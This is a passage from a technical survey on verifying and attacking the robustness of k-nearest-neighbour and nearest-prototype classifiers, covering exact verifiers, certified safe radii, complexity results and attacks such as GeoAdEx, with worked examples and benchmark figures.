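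To prove completeness, suppose that the classifier is stable with label A. Every path that the verifier keeps comes with an input at which the path's k points are nearest neighbours. Each most frequent label on the path is therefore a possible output of the real classifier at that input. Since the classifier is stable, that label must be A, so the verifier collects no other label and reports stability. This argument requires the verifier to exclude paths that never occur, but it doesn't require the paths to cover the whole region, which is needed only for soundness.

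The same reasoning gives refutations, because if the verifier collects a second label, the linear program has also produced an input where that label wins or ties. If that input lies on a bisector, the refutation may depend on the tie-breaking rule.

Rounding is a risk here as well. Solvers usually accept tiny violations of the conditions, so a report that no solution exists is not quite a proof. But whenever linear conditions have no common solution, they can be multiplied by non-negative weights and added to give a contradiction. The three-point example does this with a weight of 1 for each of the two comparisons, giving $w_2\ge0.183$, which contradicts the limit of 0.15. A verifier can take the weights from the solver and redo the addition with exact fractions, which is much easier than solving the problem exactly.

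### What it costs

In the worst case, the graph has few arrows and the verifier must check all $\binom{N}{k}$ neighbour sets. For a fixed k, the time is polynomial in the number of training points and features, but the exponent grows with k. Cutting the region doesn't remove this problem, and it can multiply the number of graphs by a factor exponential in the number of features.

For small regions, the number of relevant sets is often far lower. A training point can never vote if k others are certainly closer, so the verifier can delete it. It can also delete it from the conditions of the linear programs, because the nearest k points always come from those that remain. At the other end, a point always votes if fewer than k of the others could ever be at least as close. Suppose that k = 5 and the training set has 1,000 points:

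1. If 12 points remain after the deletions, there are 792 possible neighbour sets instead of 8.25 trillion.
2. If three of the 12 always vote, the other nine compete for two places, which leaves 36 sets.
3. If the three certain votes are two for A and one for B, then B can win only by taking both remaining places. With four B points among the nine, there are six ways to do that.

The verifier then solves at most six linear programs to decide whether A is stable. Each has 14 conditions besides the limits of the box, because both chosen B points must be at least as close as each of the other seven competitors. The arrows may rule out some of these six programs as well.

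The order of the points within a path doesn't affect the vote, so a verifier should test each set of points once, rather than up to 120 times for k = 5. The verifier can also run the faster tests first and use linear programs only for inputs that those tests leave undecided. This doesn't change any answer, because the faster tests are sound.

These savings shrink as the region grows. $S$ is proportional to $\tau$ while $D$ stays the same, so arrows disappear and more training points can vote. A larger k has a similar effect, because the verifier must find more training points that are certainly closer before it can delete a point. Dense data and many features can also reduce the savings. If two training points differ by 0.1 in each of 100 features and $\tau=0.02$, then $S=0.4$, so there is an arrow between them only if their squared distances from the original input differ by more than 0.4.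 Better arithmetic can't reduce this number, because the attacker can shift the comparison by that much.

### Manhattan and other distances

The linear programs work for Euclidean distance because every comparison between distances is linear. Weighted Euclidean distance is no harder, since rescaling the features turns it into ordinary Euclidean distance. With Manhattan distance, the difficulty depends on k.

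For k = 1, comparing pairs is enough. Take a training point $b$ with a rival label, and move the input as close to it in every feature as the box allows. Each move towards $b$ reduces the distance to $b$ by the full length of the move, and it can't reduce the distance to any other training point by more. So $b$ compares most favourably with every other training point at the same input, the point of the box closest to $b$. If another training point is closer than $b$ there, it is closer everywhere in the box. A verifier therefore has to run this check only once for each training point with a rival label. This explains why Voráček and Hein could list this combination of distance and region as solvable in polynomial time.

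The three-point example is unstable under Manhattan distance. The point of the box closest to the B point, (0, 1.2), is (0, 0.15), which is 1.05 from the B point and 1.15 from each A point. Under Euclidean distance, no single input favours the B point most over both A points. One corner of the box favours it most over (1, 0), and another favours it most over (−1, 0).

For k = 3, B needs two votes, and the input that is best for one B point may be bad for the other. The verifier must again check whether all the conditions can hold at a single input, but they are no longer linear, because each absolute value has a kink where the input equals a training value. Cutting the box at those values makes every term $|w_i-u_i|$ linear within each piece, so the same linear programs give an exact answer. If ten features each have one training value inside their range, there are 1,024 pieces, and every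 further training value adds more.

This growth is probably unavoidable in general. Barceló and colleagues study sets of features that are enough to fix the label, whatever values the other features take. Checking such a set is a stability question over a box in which some sides have length zero and the others are unlimited. With Manhattan distance, the unlimited sides can be made finite, because once a feature has passed every training value, moving it further changes all the distances equally. They show that the check then takes polynomial time for k = 1 but is coNP-complete for any fixed odd k of 3 or more, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, such as deciding whether a logical formula can be true. With Euclidean distance, the check takes polynomial time for every fixed k. Boxes with equal, short sides may be easier, but an exact verifier that accepts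 arbitrary boxes can't run in polynomial time on all of them under Manhattan distance unless P = NP.

The argument that repeated cutting eventually proves every stable input needs only a limit on how much each distance can change within a small box. It therefore also covers Manhattan distance and the maximum norm, with a different value of $r$. For those distances, a verifier can start with cuts and interval bounds alone, but it may need a very large number of boxes when the margin is thin.

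## Computing a safe radius for an input

A verifier that takes one perturbation region at a time can only say whether that region is safe. It is often more useful to know how large the region can grow before the label changes. For an input $x$ with label A, this size is the minimum adversarial perturbation,

$$r^*(x)=\min\{\,\|d\| : C(x+d)\neq\{A\}\,\},$$

where $d$ is the change and $\|d\|$ is its size, by whatever measure limits the attacker. A tie counts as a change of label here, so the classifier is stable over the region of radius $r$ exactly when $r<r^*(x)$. One number therefore answers the stability question for every radius. Robustness figures usually count a misclassified input as having radius 0. The radius can also be infinite. For example, if k = 3 and only one training point has a label other than A, no change to the input can make A lose.

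Any lower bound on $r^*(x)$ is a safe radius, because no smaller change can alter the label. A successful attack gives an upper bound. A region verifier can find a safe radius by bisection, repeatedly halving the gap between the largest radius it has proved safe and the smallest at which it has failed. Ten halvings shrink the gap about a thousandfold. With an exact verifier, both radii converge to $r^*(x)$. If the verifier is sound but incomplete, the largest proved radius is still safe, but the verifier may also fail at safe radii.

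### One quadratic program per rival point

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, gave the first algorithm that computes the radius directly, for k = 1 and Euclidean distance. The smallest change that alters the label does not always lie on a straight line from the input to a training point with another label, although Sitawarin and Wagner had claimed that it does. Suppose the input is (0, 0) and the training points are (4, 1), labelled A, and (4, −1.5), labelled B. Their bisector is the horizontal line $w_2=-0.25$, so moving the input down by 0.25 is enough. Moving it towards the B point takes a change of 0.71, and this distance grows without limit as the two training points move further to the right.

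The algorithm uses the same linear conditions as the exact region verifier for k = 1, but looks for the smallest change that satisfies them. For a rival point $v$, meaning a training point with a label other than A, there is one condition for each A point $u$:

$$d\cdot(v-u)\;\ge\;c_u,\qquad c_u=\tfrac12\big(\|x-v\|^2-\|x-u\|^2\big).$$

Minimising $\tfrac12\|d\|^2$ under these conditions is a convex quadratic program, because the objective is a convex quadratic function and the conditions are linear. The algorithm solves one program for each rival point, and the length of the shortest solution is $r^*(x)$. It doesn't need to check that $v$ is the closest rival, because if another rival is closer, the label still isn't A.

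In the earlier three-point example, the input is (0, 0), the A points are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the B point is (0, 1.2). The shortest solution is $d=(0,\,0.183)$, which moves the input to the point equidistant from all three.

The number of convex quadratic programs is at most the number of training points, and each takes polynomial time to solve, so the whole computation takes polynomial time. Building the full Voronoi diagram would take time exponential in the number of features. For ReLU neural networks and tree ensembles, finding the minimum adversarial perturbation is NP-hard. The programs become linear if the attacker's limit is on the largest change to any feature or on the sum of changes across features.

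### Lower bounds from the dual problem

A verifier can get a safe radius without solving the programs. Give each A point $u$ a weight $\lambda_u\ge0$ and add up the weighted conditions. Any change $d$ that satisfies them all also satisfies $d\cdot s\ge c$, where

$$s=\sum_u\lambda_u(v-u),\qquad c=\sum_u\lambda_u c_u.$$

Since $\|d-s\|^2$ is never negative,

$$\tfrac12\|d\|^2\;\ge\; d\cdot s-\tfrac12\|s\|^2\;\ge\; c-\tfrac12\|s\|^2.$$

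The right-hand side doesn't depend on $d$, so it bounds every attack that makes $v$ the nearest point. The dual problem is to choose non-negative weights that maximize this bound. Any non-negative weights are feasible and give a proved lower bound, and the best weights give the true minimum, provided that $v$ doesn't coincide with an A point. Bounding $r^*(x)$ requires weights for every rival, and the smallest of the resulting bounds is the safe radius.

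In the three-point example, a weight of 0.05 for each A point proves that no change shorter than 0.172 can succeed. Weights of about 0.076 give the exact answer, 0.183.

The simplest choice is to give a positive weight to only one A point. The best weight then has a formula, and the bound is the distance from the input to the bisector of $u$ and $v$:

$$R(u,v)=\frac{\max\big(\|x-v\|^2-\|x-u\|^2,\;0\big)}{2\,\|u-v\|}.$$

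To make $v$ the nearest point, the attacker has to reach the bisectors with all A points, so the largest of these distances counts. The attacker is free to choose $v$, so the smallest result over all rivals counts:

$$r^*(x)\;\ge\;\min_v\,\max_u\,R(u,v).$$

For an input at 0, an A point at 2 and a B point at 3, the bound is $(9-4)/(2\cdot1)=2.5$. The bisector of the two points is also at 2.5, so the bound is exact.

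In the three-point example the formula gives only 0.141, because the attacker has to cross two bisectors at once. Voráček and Hein found a simple check for whether the bound is exact. It uses the pair $u$, $v$ that determines the bound and the point on their bisector closest to the input. If this point is at least as close to $v$ as to every A point, it is a successful attack, and no smaller one exists. Here the closest point on the bisector with (1, 0) is about (−0.09, 0.11), which is closer to the other A point than to the B point, so the check fails.

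### Screening out most of the work

MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, of which about 54,000 have a different label from any given test image. Solving an optimization program for each of these would be far too slow, so Wang and colleagues use two screening rules that don't change the answer.

The algorithm can skip some programs entirely. It starts with the closest rival, solves its program and stores the length of the solution. Before solving the program for another rival $v$, it computes $R(u,v)$ for a few A points. If any of these values exceeds the stored length, $v$ can't lead to a shorter attack, so the algorithm skips its program. On MNIST, this left an average of 2.53 programs to solve per image, compared with 25.49 when the algorithm didn't sort the rivals by distance first.

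The other rule removes conditions within a program. If $v$ is already closer to the input than $u$ is, the condition for $u$ holds at the start. It can be dropped if no change of length up to $\ell$ reaches the bisector, that is, if

$$\|x-u\|^2-\|x-v\|^2>2\,\ell\,\|u-v\|,$$

where $\ell$ is an upper bound on the length of the best change. One valid choice is $\ell=\|x-v\|$, because moving the input all the way to $v$ satisfies every condition.

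Few of the remaining conditions matter either. In a sample of 100 MNIST programs, the dual solutions had about 7,600 weights on average, but only about 50 were above zero. The solver therefore starts with all weights at zero and adjusts one at a time. This was over 60 times faster than using standard solvers. If the solver stops early, the current weights still give a valid lower bound.

### More than one neighbour

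For larger k and two labels, each way to choose $m=(k+1)/2$ B points and set aside $m-1$ A points gives one quadratic program, as with the linear programs for a fixed region. With 500 training points per label, going from k = 1 to k = 3 raises the number of programs from 500 to about 62 million and the number of conditions in each from 500 to 998.

The lower bound extends to larger k without this explosion:

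1. For each B point $v$, let $D_v$ be the $m$-th largest of the values $R(u,v)$. Ignoring $m-1$ A points removes at most $m-1$ of these values, so bringing the input close enough to $v$ still takes a change of at least $D_v$.
2. The attacker needs $m$ different B points, so the change must be at least as large as the $m$-th smallest of the values $D_v$.

This is the earlier count of pairwise comparisons, solved for the radius. For k = 3, with the input at 0, A points at 2 and 2.2, and B points at 3 and 3.2, the values are $D_3=2.5$ and $D_{3.2}=2.6$. The majority changes at the second smallest value, 2.6. With more than two labels, merging all the labels other than A, as before, still gives a safe radius.

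In the 2019 experiments, the bound was quite tight for k = 1. Over 100 correctly classified MNIST images, its mean was 1.370, against an exact mean of 1.491. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing, the figures were 1.073 and 1.128. For larger k, Wang and colleagues had no exact values, so they compared the bound with the smallest changes that their own attack found. These are the means for 100 images of the digits 0 and 8:

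| k | Proved lower bound | Smallest change found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 |
| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 |

At k = 9 the upper bound is 73% higher than the lower one, although the paper calls these bounds tight. The true mean could be anywhere between them, so the table doesn't show whether a larger k makes the classifier more or less stable. The attack is greedy and solves only a few of the programs, so it may account for much of the gap.

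Wang and colleagues (2020) extended the bound to Mahalanobis distances, which reweight and combine the features, and used it to learn distances that give larger safe radii.

### When the attacker's limit is not Euclidean

The bisector formula extends to other limits on the attacker. For a Euclidean classifier, the smallest change that reaches the bisector of $u$ and $v$ is

$$R_q(u,v)=\frac{\max\big(\|x-v\|^2-\|x-u\|^2,\;0\big)}{2\,\|u-v\|_{q^*}},$$

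where $q$ is the norm that limits the attacker and $q^*$ is its dual norm. If the limit is on the largest change, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute differences between $u$ and $v$. If the limit is on the sum of changes, the dual norm is the largest difference. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. For the box, this is the exact comparison $D+S<0$ from the previous section, solved for $\tau$.

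The three-point example has the same exact radius under all three limits, but the quality of the bound varies:

| Attacker's limit | Bound from one bisector | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| Euclidean length | 0.141 | 0.183 |
| Largest change | 0.100 | 0.183 |

When the sum of the changes is limited, the smallest change that reaches either bisector alters only the second feature. This works equally well against both A points, so the bound is exact. A box limits each feature separately, so the attacker can also change the first feature without having to change the second any less. Doing so helps against one A point but hurts against the other, and the bound is not exact because it leaves out the second effect.

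### Certificates for nearest-prototype classifiers

The results for k = 1 also apply to nearest-prototype classifiers, whose learned points, called prototypes, are far fewer than the training points they replace. In 2020, Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, proved an even simpler bound. Let $a$ be the distance from the input to the nearest prototype and $b$ the distance to the nearest one with a different label. Then

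$$r^*(x)\ge\frac{b-a}{2},$$

because a change of size $r$ adds at most $r$ to the first distance and takes at most $r$ off the second. The classifier has to compute both distances anyway, so the certificate is almost free. Saralajew and colleagues call it the hypothesis margin. It is the distance that every prototype could move, each in any direction, without changing the label of this input.

The proof uses little more than the triangle inequality, but it requires the limit on the attacker's perturbation to be measured with the same distance the classifier uses. It extends to kNN with two labels and odd $k$ if $a$ and $b$ are replaced by the distances to the $m$-th nearest A point and the $m$-th nearest B point.

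The bound can be very loose. For an input at 0 and prototypes at 2 and 3, it gives 0.5 instead of 2.5. The reason is clear from rewriting the Euclidean formula for the two prototypes at distances $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{b^2-a^2}{2\,\|u-v\|}=\frac{b-a}{2}\cdot\frac{a+b}{\|u-v\|}.$$

By the triangle inequality, $\|u-v\|$ is at most $a+b$, so the last factor is at least 1. It equals 1 when the input lies on the line segment between the prototypes, and it is large when the prototypes are close together and far from the input. In the example it is 5.

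On an MNIST classifier with 4,000 prototypes, Voráček and Hein found a mean safe radius of 0.39 with the hypothesis margin and 1.86 with the bisector formula. The latter rose to 1.96 when they also required pixel values to stay between 0 and 1, and the exact mean was 1.99. They also rechecked one of the classifiers of Saralajew and colleagues, whose own bound certified 34.4% of MNIST test images against Euclidean changes of up to 1.58. The exact figure was 67.1%, so the bound had failed to certify almost half of the robust images.

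Exact radii were also practical to compute. On a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the check described earlier confirmed that the bound was already exact for 72% to 76% of the correctly classified images, depending on the attacker's limit. The average was below 1.6 programs per image, compared with a worst case of 1,152.

If the attacker's limit uses a different measure from the classifier's distance, the hypothesis margin must be multiplied by a conversion factor. For a Euclidean classifier and a limit on the largest change to any one feature, the factor is $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ features. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the conversion divides the safe radius by 28. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that such converted guarantees are often too weak in practice, and the dual-norm formula avoids this loss.

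Voráček and Hein also certified robustness under LPIPS, a distance that compares images through the activations of a fixed neural network and matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. Their classifier labelled 80.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 40.5% under LPIPS attacks, while an earlier neural network trained against such attacks had an accuracy of only 9.8% under them. However, attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 reduced the certified classifier's accuracy to 0%.

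### How hard the exact radius is

Euclidean distance is the favourable case. Barceló and colleagues studied whether some change of at most a given size alters the prediction, for two labels and odd k, with the size measured in the classifier's own distance:

| Features | Distance | Fixed k | k can grow with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Euclidean | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Continuous | Manhattan | NP-complete, even for k = 1 | NP-complete |
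| Binary | Hamming (number of differing features) | NP-complete, even for k = 1 | NP-complete |

An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, but a proposed solution is easy to check. With Euclidean distance, the difficulty comes from choosing which rival points to approach together. Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is hard by turning a network into a dataset in which a small adversarial perturbation exists exactly when the network contains a group of nodes all connected to one another. Finding such a group is a well-known hard problem.

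With Manhattan distance, the problem is hard even with one training point per label. Suppose that the input has the value 0 in some feature, the A point has 9.5 and the B point has 10. Raising the feature from 0 to 9.5 brings the input closer to both points equally, so the attacker gains nothing. The last half unit shifts the comparison by 1 in favour of B. The attacker therefore has to raise the feature all the way to 10 or leave it alone. The change required and the resulting gain differ between features, and choosing the best set of features within a limit on the total change is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. A box limits each feature separately, so the features don't share a limit.

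These results concern the exact radius, and good bounds may still be quick to compute. Under the maximum norm, computing the exact radius is NP-hard, but Voráček and Hein's method takes close to linear time to find the smallest change that reaches a single bisector. On an MNIST classifier from Saralajew and colleagues, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, this method and a stronger attack together cut the share of undecided images from 4.2% to 0.3%.

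NP-hardness also describes the worst case, and general-purpose solvers can often handle typical cases. Barceló and colleagues tried two approaches on binary features, both for k = 1. The first is an integer quadratic program that minimises the number of feature flips needed to make the nearest point with the other label closer than the nearest point with the original label. The second uses a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical constraints. An input is closer to a B point than to an A point exactly when it agrees with the B point on more than half of the features where the two points differ. The SAT version encodes this condition as one constraint for each pair of an A point and a B point, or 250,000 constraints for 500 points per label. It finds the smallest number of flips by binary search.

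Answers could be computed in under two minutes for problems with hundreds of features and thousands of training points. Integer programming scaled better than SAT solving, although it ran on eight threads and the SAT solver on one. In one example with black-and-white MNIST images, the smallest change that turned a 4 into a 9 flipped 13 of the 784 pixels.

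## Testing with attacks and combining tests with proofs

As k grows, exact radii quickly become too slow to compute, and proved lower bounds can be much smaller than the exact values. A successful attack refutes stability and gives an upper bound on $r^*(x)$, but a failed attack does not prove stability. This matters especially for kNN, where the standard attacks on neural networks can fail even when a tiny perturbation would change the prediction.

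### Why ordinary gradient attacks get stuck

Most attacks on neural networks use gradient descent. They calculate how a tiny change in each feature affects the network's scores, move the input in the direction that most lowers the current label's score relative to the others, and repeat. In kNN, the votes depend only on which k training points are nearest, so they are constant inside each order-k Voronoi cell and change only at its edges. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere.

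Suppose k = 3 and six training points lie at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with labels A, A, B, A, B and A. For an input at 1.9, the nearest points are 1, 2 and 3, so A wins by two votes to one. At 2.5, the point at 4 replaces the one at 1 and the predicted label changes to B. At 3.5, it changes back to A. A gradient attack that starts at 1.9 finds a slope of zero and never moves, although shifting the input by 0.6 would change the label.

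Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, replaced the vote with a smooth substitute. Their attack picks some training points $x_i$ near the input and minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\,\sigma\big(\|x_i-(x+d)\|-\eta\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha t}}.$$

Here $\eta$ approximates the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, and $w_i$ is 1 for points with the label the attacker wants and −1 for the rest. Each $\sigma$ is close to 0 for a point well within that distance and close to 1 for a point well beyond it. Minimising the sum therefore moves the input towards places where more of the k nearest neighbours have the attacker's label.

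In the example, take the two B points, $\eta=1.1$ and $\alpha=4$. The slope at 1.9 is now about −0.14, so the search moves right, passes 2.5 and settles at 3, halfway between the B points. The real classifier returns B there, but the change is 1.1 instead of 0.6. A penalty on the size of the change reduces this overshoot. The attack must also run the real classifier on its result, because a good score on the substitute doesn't guarantee a new label.

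Weak attacks can make a classifier look very robust. Sitawarin and Wagner tested a kNN classifier that labelled 95.7% of MNIST test images correctly. Accuracy fell only to 78% when a simple attack moved each image towards the mean of a few nearby images of another digit, but it fell to 6% when the attack used the mean of all images of another digit. Neither attack limited the size of the change. Without a limit, an attacker can turn any image into another digit, so accuracy stayed as high as 78% only because the first attack was weak.

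A year later, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, improved the gradient attack. The new version updates $\eta$ and the chosen training points as the input moves, and starts from several nearby images with other labels. It is also designed to bring the attacker's points slightly closer than the others, so that success doesn't depend on a tie.

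The improved 2020 attack made kNN look less robust than an MNIST neural network trained on attacked images, whereas the 2019 attack had made it look more robust. For kNN with k = 5, the smallest changes found averaged 3.32 with the 2019 attack and 2.19 with the 2020 attack. The average for the network, under a standard attack, was 2.83. Neither ranking is proven, because all these averages are upper bounds on the smallest changes needed.

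As a precaution, researchers often also run an attack that doesn't use gradients. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* for models that score an input by its similarity to training points. This is a sensible check, but the perturbation that a gradient-free attack finds can also be much larger than the true minimum.

### Searching cell by cell

The region-based attack in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* uses no gradients. It solves one convex program for each cell with a different label, much like the exact radius computation in the previous section, so its exact version finds the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction.

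For k = 1, this exact version shows how much other attacks overestimate the radius. On MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, compressed to 25 features, the true average radius, measured by the largest change to any feature, was 0.070. A gradient attack on a soft nearest-neighbour substitute gave 0.262, and a gradient-free attack gave 0.251.

For larger k there are too many cells, so the attack searches only those that contain one of the 50 nearest training points with another label. For k = 1, this shortcut's averages over nine datasets were at most 0.003 above the exact ones. For k = 3 it can fail completely. In the six-point example, the B points at 2 and 4 both lie in cells classified as A. The only cell classified as B runs from 2.5 to 3.5 and contains no B point, so the shortcut never searches it. The paper claims that the shortcut always returns a point with a different label, which is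 true for k = 1 but not for this example.

In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner compared these attacks on images of the digits 3 and 5, with 2,000 training images and all 784 pixels. The table gives the average Euclidean size of the changes found and the approximate total running time:

| k | Region-based, exact | Region-based, 50 cells | Gradient attack, 2019 | Gradient attack, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
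| 1 | 2.475 (30 hours) | 2.475 (2 hours) | 3.434 (1 minute) | 2.748 (5 minutes) |
| 3 | too slow | 2.986 (11 hours) | 3.913 (1 minute) | 2.967 (5 minutes) |
| 5 | too slow | 3.247 (44 hours) | 3.976 (1 minute) | 3.091 (5 minutes) |

For k = 1, the 2019 attack overestimates the radius by 39% on average and the 2020 attack by 11%. For k = 3 and k = 5, the 2020 attack finds smaller changes than the other attacks tested, in a fraction of the time, but its error is unknown because nobody computed the true minimum.

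### GeoAdEx

GeoAdEx, the algorithm of Sitawarin and colleagues, searches outward from the input instead of picking cells in advance. The walls of an order-k Voronoi cell are called facets, and each is part of a bisector. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the cell that contains the input, and put its facets in a queue ordered by their distance from the input.
2. Take the closest facet from the queue. If the cell behind it has another label, stop, because the distance to this facet is the minimum adversarial perturbation.
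3. Otherwise, add the facets of the new cell to the queue and return to step 2.

In the six-point example, the first cell has facets at 1.5 and 2.5, which are 0.4 and 0.6 away from the input. GeoAdEx takes the closer one first. The cell behind it belongs to the points 0, 1 and 2, so A wins the vote there, and the cell has no other facets. The algorithm then takes the facet at 2.5, finds that B wins behind it, and returns 0.6.

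The answer is exact because GeoAdEx stops at a facet whose distance from the input is $r^*(x)$. The straight line from the input to the closest point where the label changes crosses only facets that are at most $r^*(x)$ away from the input. Until GeoAdEx reaches the end of this line, one of these facets is always in the queue, so the algorithm never takes a facet farther away than $r^*(x)$. The facet where it stops can't be closer than $r^*(x)$ either, because the label changes there.

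This also means that if the search stops early, the distance to the last facet taken is still a valid lower bound, so the exact version of GeoAdEx is both an attack and a verifier. In the example, stopping after one facet would prove that every change smaller than 0.4 is safe.

The exact version is slow because a cell can have up to $k(N-k)$ facets. The approximate version considers only bisectors with training points close to those that define the current cell, usually the 20 closest to each. It also runs the 2020 gradient attack first and ignores any facet farther from the input than the adversarial example this attack finds. The approximate version can miss facets or whole cells, so it no longer guarantees a minimum or a lower bound. Any attack it reports is still valid, because it checks the final facet against the full set of bisectors.

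Sitawarin and colleagues tested the approximate version in 2021 on seven datasets with 490 to 15,000 training points and 2 to 54 features. They used 100 test inputs at a time and a limit of 100 seconds per input. The strongest competitor on every dataset was the 2020 gradient attack. The table shows the average Euclidean size of the changes found and the total time in seconds:

| Dataset | k = 3, GeoAdEx | k = 3, gradient | k = 7, GeoAdEx | k = 7, gradient | Time, GeoAdEx | Time, gradient |
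|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.3646 | 0.4242 | 0.5134 | 0.5110 | 3,351 | 654 |
| Covtype | 0.1448 | 0.1931 | 0.2153 | 0.2528 | 727 | 1,225 |
| Diabetes | 0.0786 | 0.1055 | 0.1202 | 0.1259 | 1,987 | 465 |
| Fourclass | 0.1073 | 0.1079 | 0.1109 | 0.1129 | 1,424 | 336 |
| Gaussian | 0.0426 | 0.0442 | 0.0425 | 0.0463 | 2,525 | 811 |
| Letters | 0.1091 | 0.1128 | 0.1151 | 0.1127 | 4,030 | 3,372 |
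| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 0.1509 | 0.1554 | 0.1692 | 0.1662 | 6,427 | 972 |

GeoAdEx reduced the average change by 11% for k = 3, 8% for k = 5 and 4% for k = 7. In the three cases where it did worse at k = 7, the differences are smaller than the published confidence intervals. It does best when the classes overlap, because small cells with another label then lie close to the input, and other attacks easily miss them. On the Gaussian dataset with k = 7, the region-based shortcut found changes about five times as large as GeoAdEx's.

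The running times are only a rough guide, because the published table repeats the same times for k = 3, 5 and 7, which is probably a copying error. For k = 1, where all the exact methods give the same answer, the algorithm of Wang and colleagues is much faster. It took 333 seconds on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 19,307 for GeoAdEx.

### Counting proved, refuted and undecided inputs

An attack and a sound verifier complement each other, so it makes sense to run both. Suppose the verifier proves that 150 of 200 test inputs are stable and the attack shows that another 30 are not, leaving 20 undecided. An exact verifier later finds that 14 of those 20 are stable and 6 are not.

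| Method | Proved stable | Refuted | Undecided | True share of stable inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alone | 0 | 30 | 170 | at most 85% |
| Sound verifier alone | 150 | 0 | 50 | at least 75% |
| Both | 150 | 30 | 20 | 75% to 85% |
| Exact verifier | 164 | 36 | 0 | 82% |

For the same classifier, someone who ran only the attack might report 85% stability, and someone who ran only the verifier might report 75%. Neither method decides the remaining 10% of inputs, so the classifier may or may not be stable on them. A stronger attack can only lower the 85% upper limit, and a more precise verifier can only raise the 75% lower limit. An exact verifier would decide all 20 of the undecided inputs, so it makes sense to save it for those.

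Measuring robustness also requires the recorded labels, because a misclassified input doesn't count as robust. Suppose the classifier mislabels 6 of the 150 proved inputs and 4 of the 20 undecided ones. Then 144 inputs are certainly robust and another 16 might be, so robustness is between 72% and 80%.

For altered training data, *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* follows its quick check with tests on concrete datasets to look for actual violations of robustness. For most test inputs, the check and the tests together determined whether the prediction was robust.

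### When an input is both proved and refuted

No input can be both stable and unstable over the same region, so a contradiction between the verifier and the attack means that something is wrong. There are several things to check:

- The altered input may lie outside the region that the verifier analysed, for example because the attack used a box and the verifier a Euclidean limit.
- The attack may have fooled only its smooth substitute. Running the real classifier on the altered input will show this.
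- The verifier and the classifier may differ in their training data, scaling, value of k or tie-breaking rule.

If none of these explains the contradiction, the verifier is unsound. In an earlier example, the region was [−1, 1], the training points were at −3, −3.1 and 4, and a zonotope verifier that stopped its search too early would miss the point at 4. Suppose that k = 1, the first two points have label A and the third has label B. The faulty verifier would report that the label is always A, but the real classifier returns B at 1.

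To catch such bugs, testers should run the verifier on inputs that an attack has already shown to be unstable, and run attacks on inputs that the verifier has proved stable. These runs can reveal contradictions, but they don't add to the count of stable inputs. If the attack is weak, finding no contradictions is only weak evidence that the verifier is correct.

### From the verified model to the running system

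A proof applies to the classifier that the verifier analysed, which may differ from the program in use. Common differences include rounding, approximate neighbour search and an encoder that transforms the input before the kNN step. The proof carries over to the program only if the verifier models the differences between them. A counterexample found by running the program is valid for that program regardless of such differences.

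Rounding can change which training point a program picks as nearest. Programs often compute a squared distance as $x^2-2xy+y^2$. For the input 10,000 and training points at 10,001 and 10,002, the true squared distances are 1 and 4. Single-precision numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so after rounding, both results are 0. The two points then tie, and the program may choose the wrong one. If each computed squared distance is within $e$ of the true one, a verifier can allow for this by requiring $D+S<-2e$ instead of $D+S<0$ in the exact comparison of two training points.

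Approximate search saves time on large datasets by not measuring every distance, but it can miss a true neighbour. If the true neighbours are labelled A, A and B, and the search replaces an A point with a B point, the predicted label changes to B. In 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner used exact search in their experiments on plain kNN. For deep kNN, which looks for neighbours in the layers of a neural network, they used hashing, which compares the input only with points that fall into the same groups. Such methods usually find a neighbour with high probability, which isn't enough for a proof. If a search for five neighbours never missed more than one, it would be enough to prove that A always gets at least four votes under exact search.

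Encoders are harder to handle because a small change in pixels may move the encoded image much further. A proof that the label is stable within 0.1 of an encoded image therefore doesn't, by itself, show that it is stable under small changes to the pixels. Gradient attacks can work backwards through the encoder. Against deep kNN, with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, the 2019 attack reduced accuracy to 17%, while an earlier attack had left it at 89%. The region-based attack can't work backwards through the encoder, because cell walls that are flat in the encoder's output are generally curved in pixel space.

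A bound on how fast distances can change can be used to prove robustness, and *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) gives one for a learned distance. If a change of size $\|d\|$ alters each distance by at most $\kappa\|d\|$, the safe radius for k = 1 is the hypothesis margin from the previous section divided by $\kappa$. With a margin of 0.5 and $\kappa=5$, every change smaller than 0.1 is safe. For larger k, the theorem requires the whole set of neighbours to stay the same and uses the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th distances. With two labels and odd k, the gap between the distances to the m-th nearest point of each label is at least as large, so using it gives a safe radius that is also at least as large.

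Another way is to pass a zonotope through the encoder, as Gehr and colleagues did with whole networks, and then compare distances in the encoder's output. With Euclidean distance, the exact comparison of two training points still works on the output zonotope, so the loss of precision comes from the encoder. Removing this loss entirely would take a lot of computation, because complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues note.

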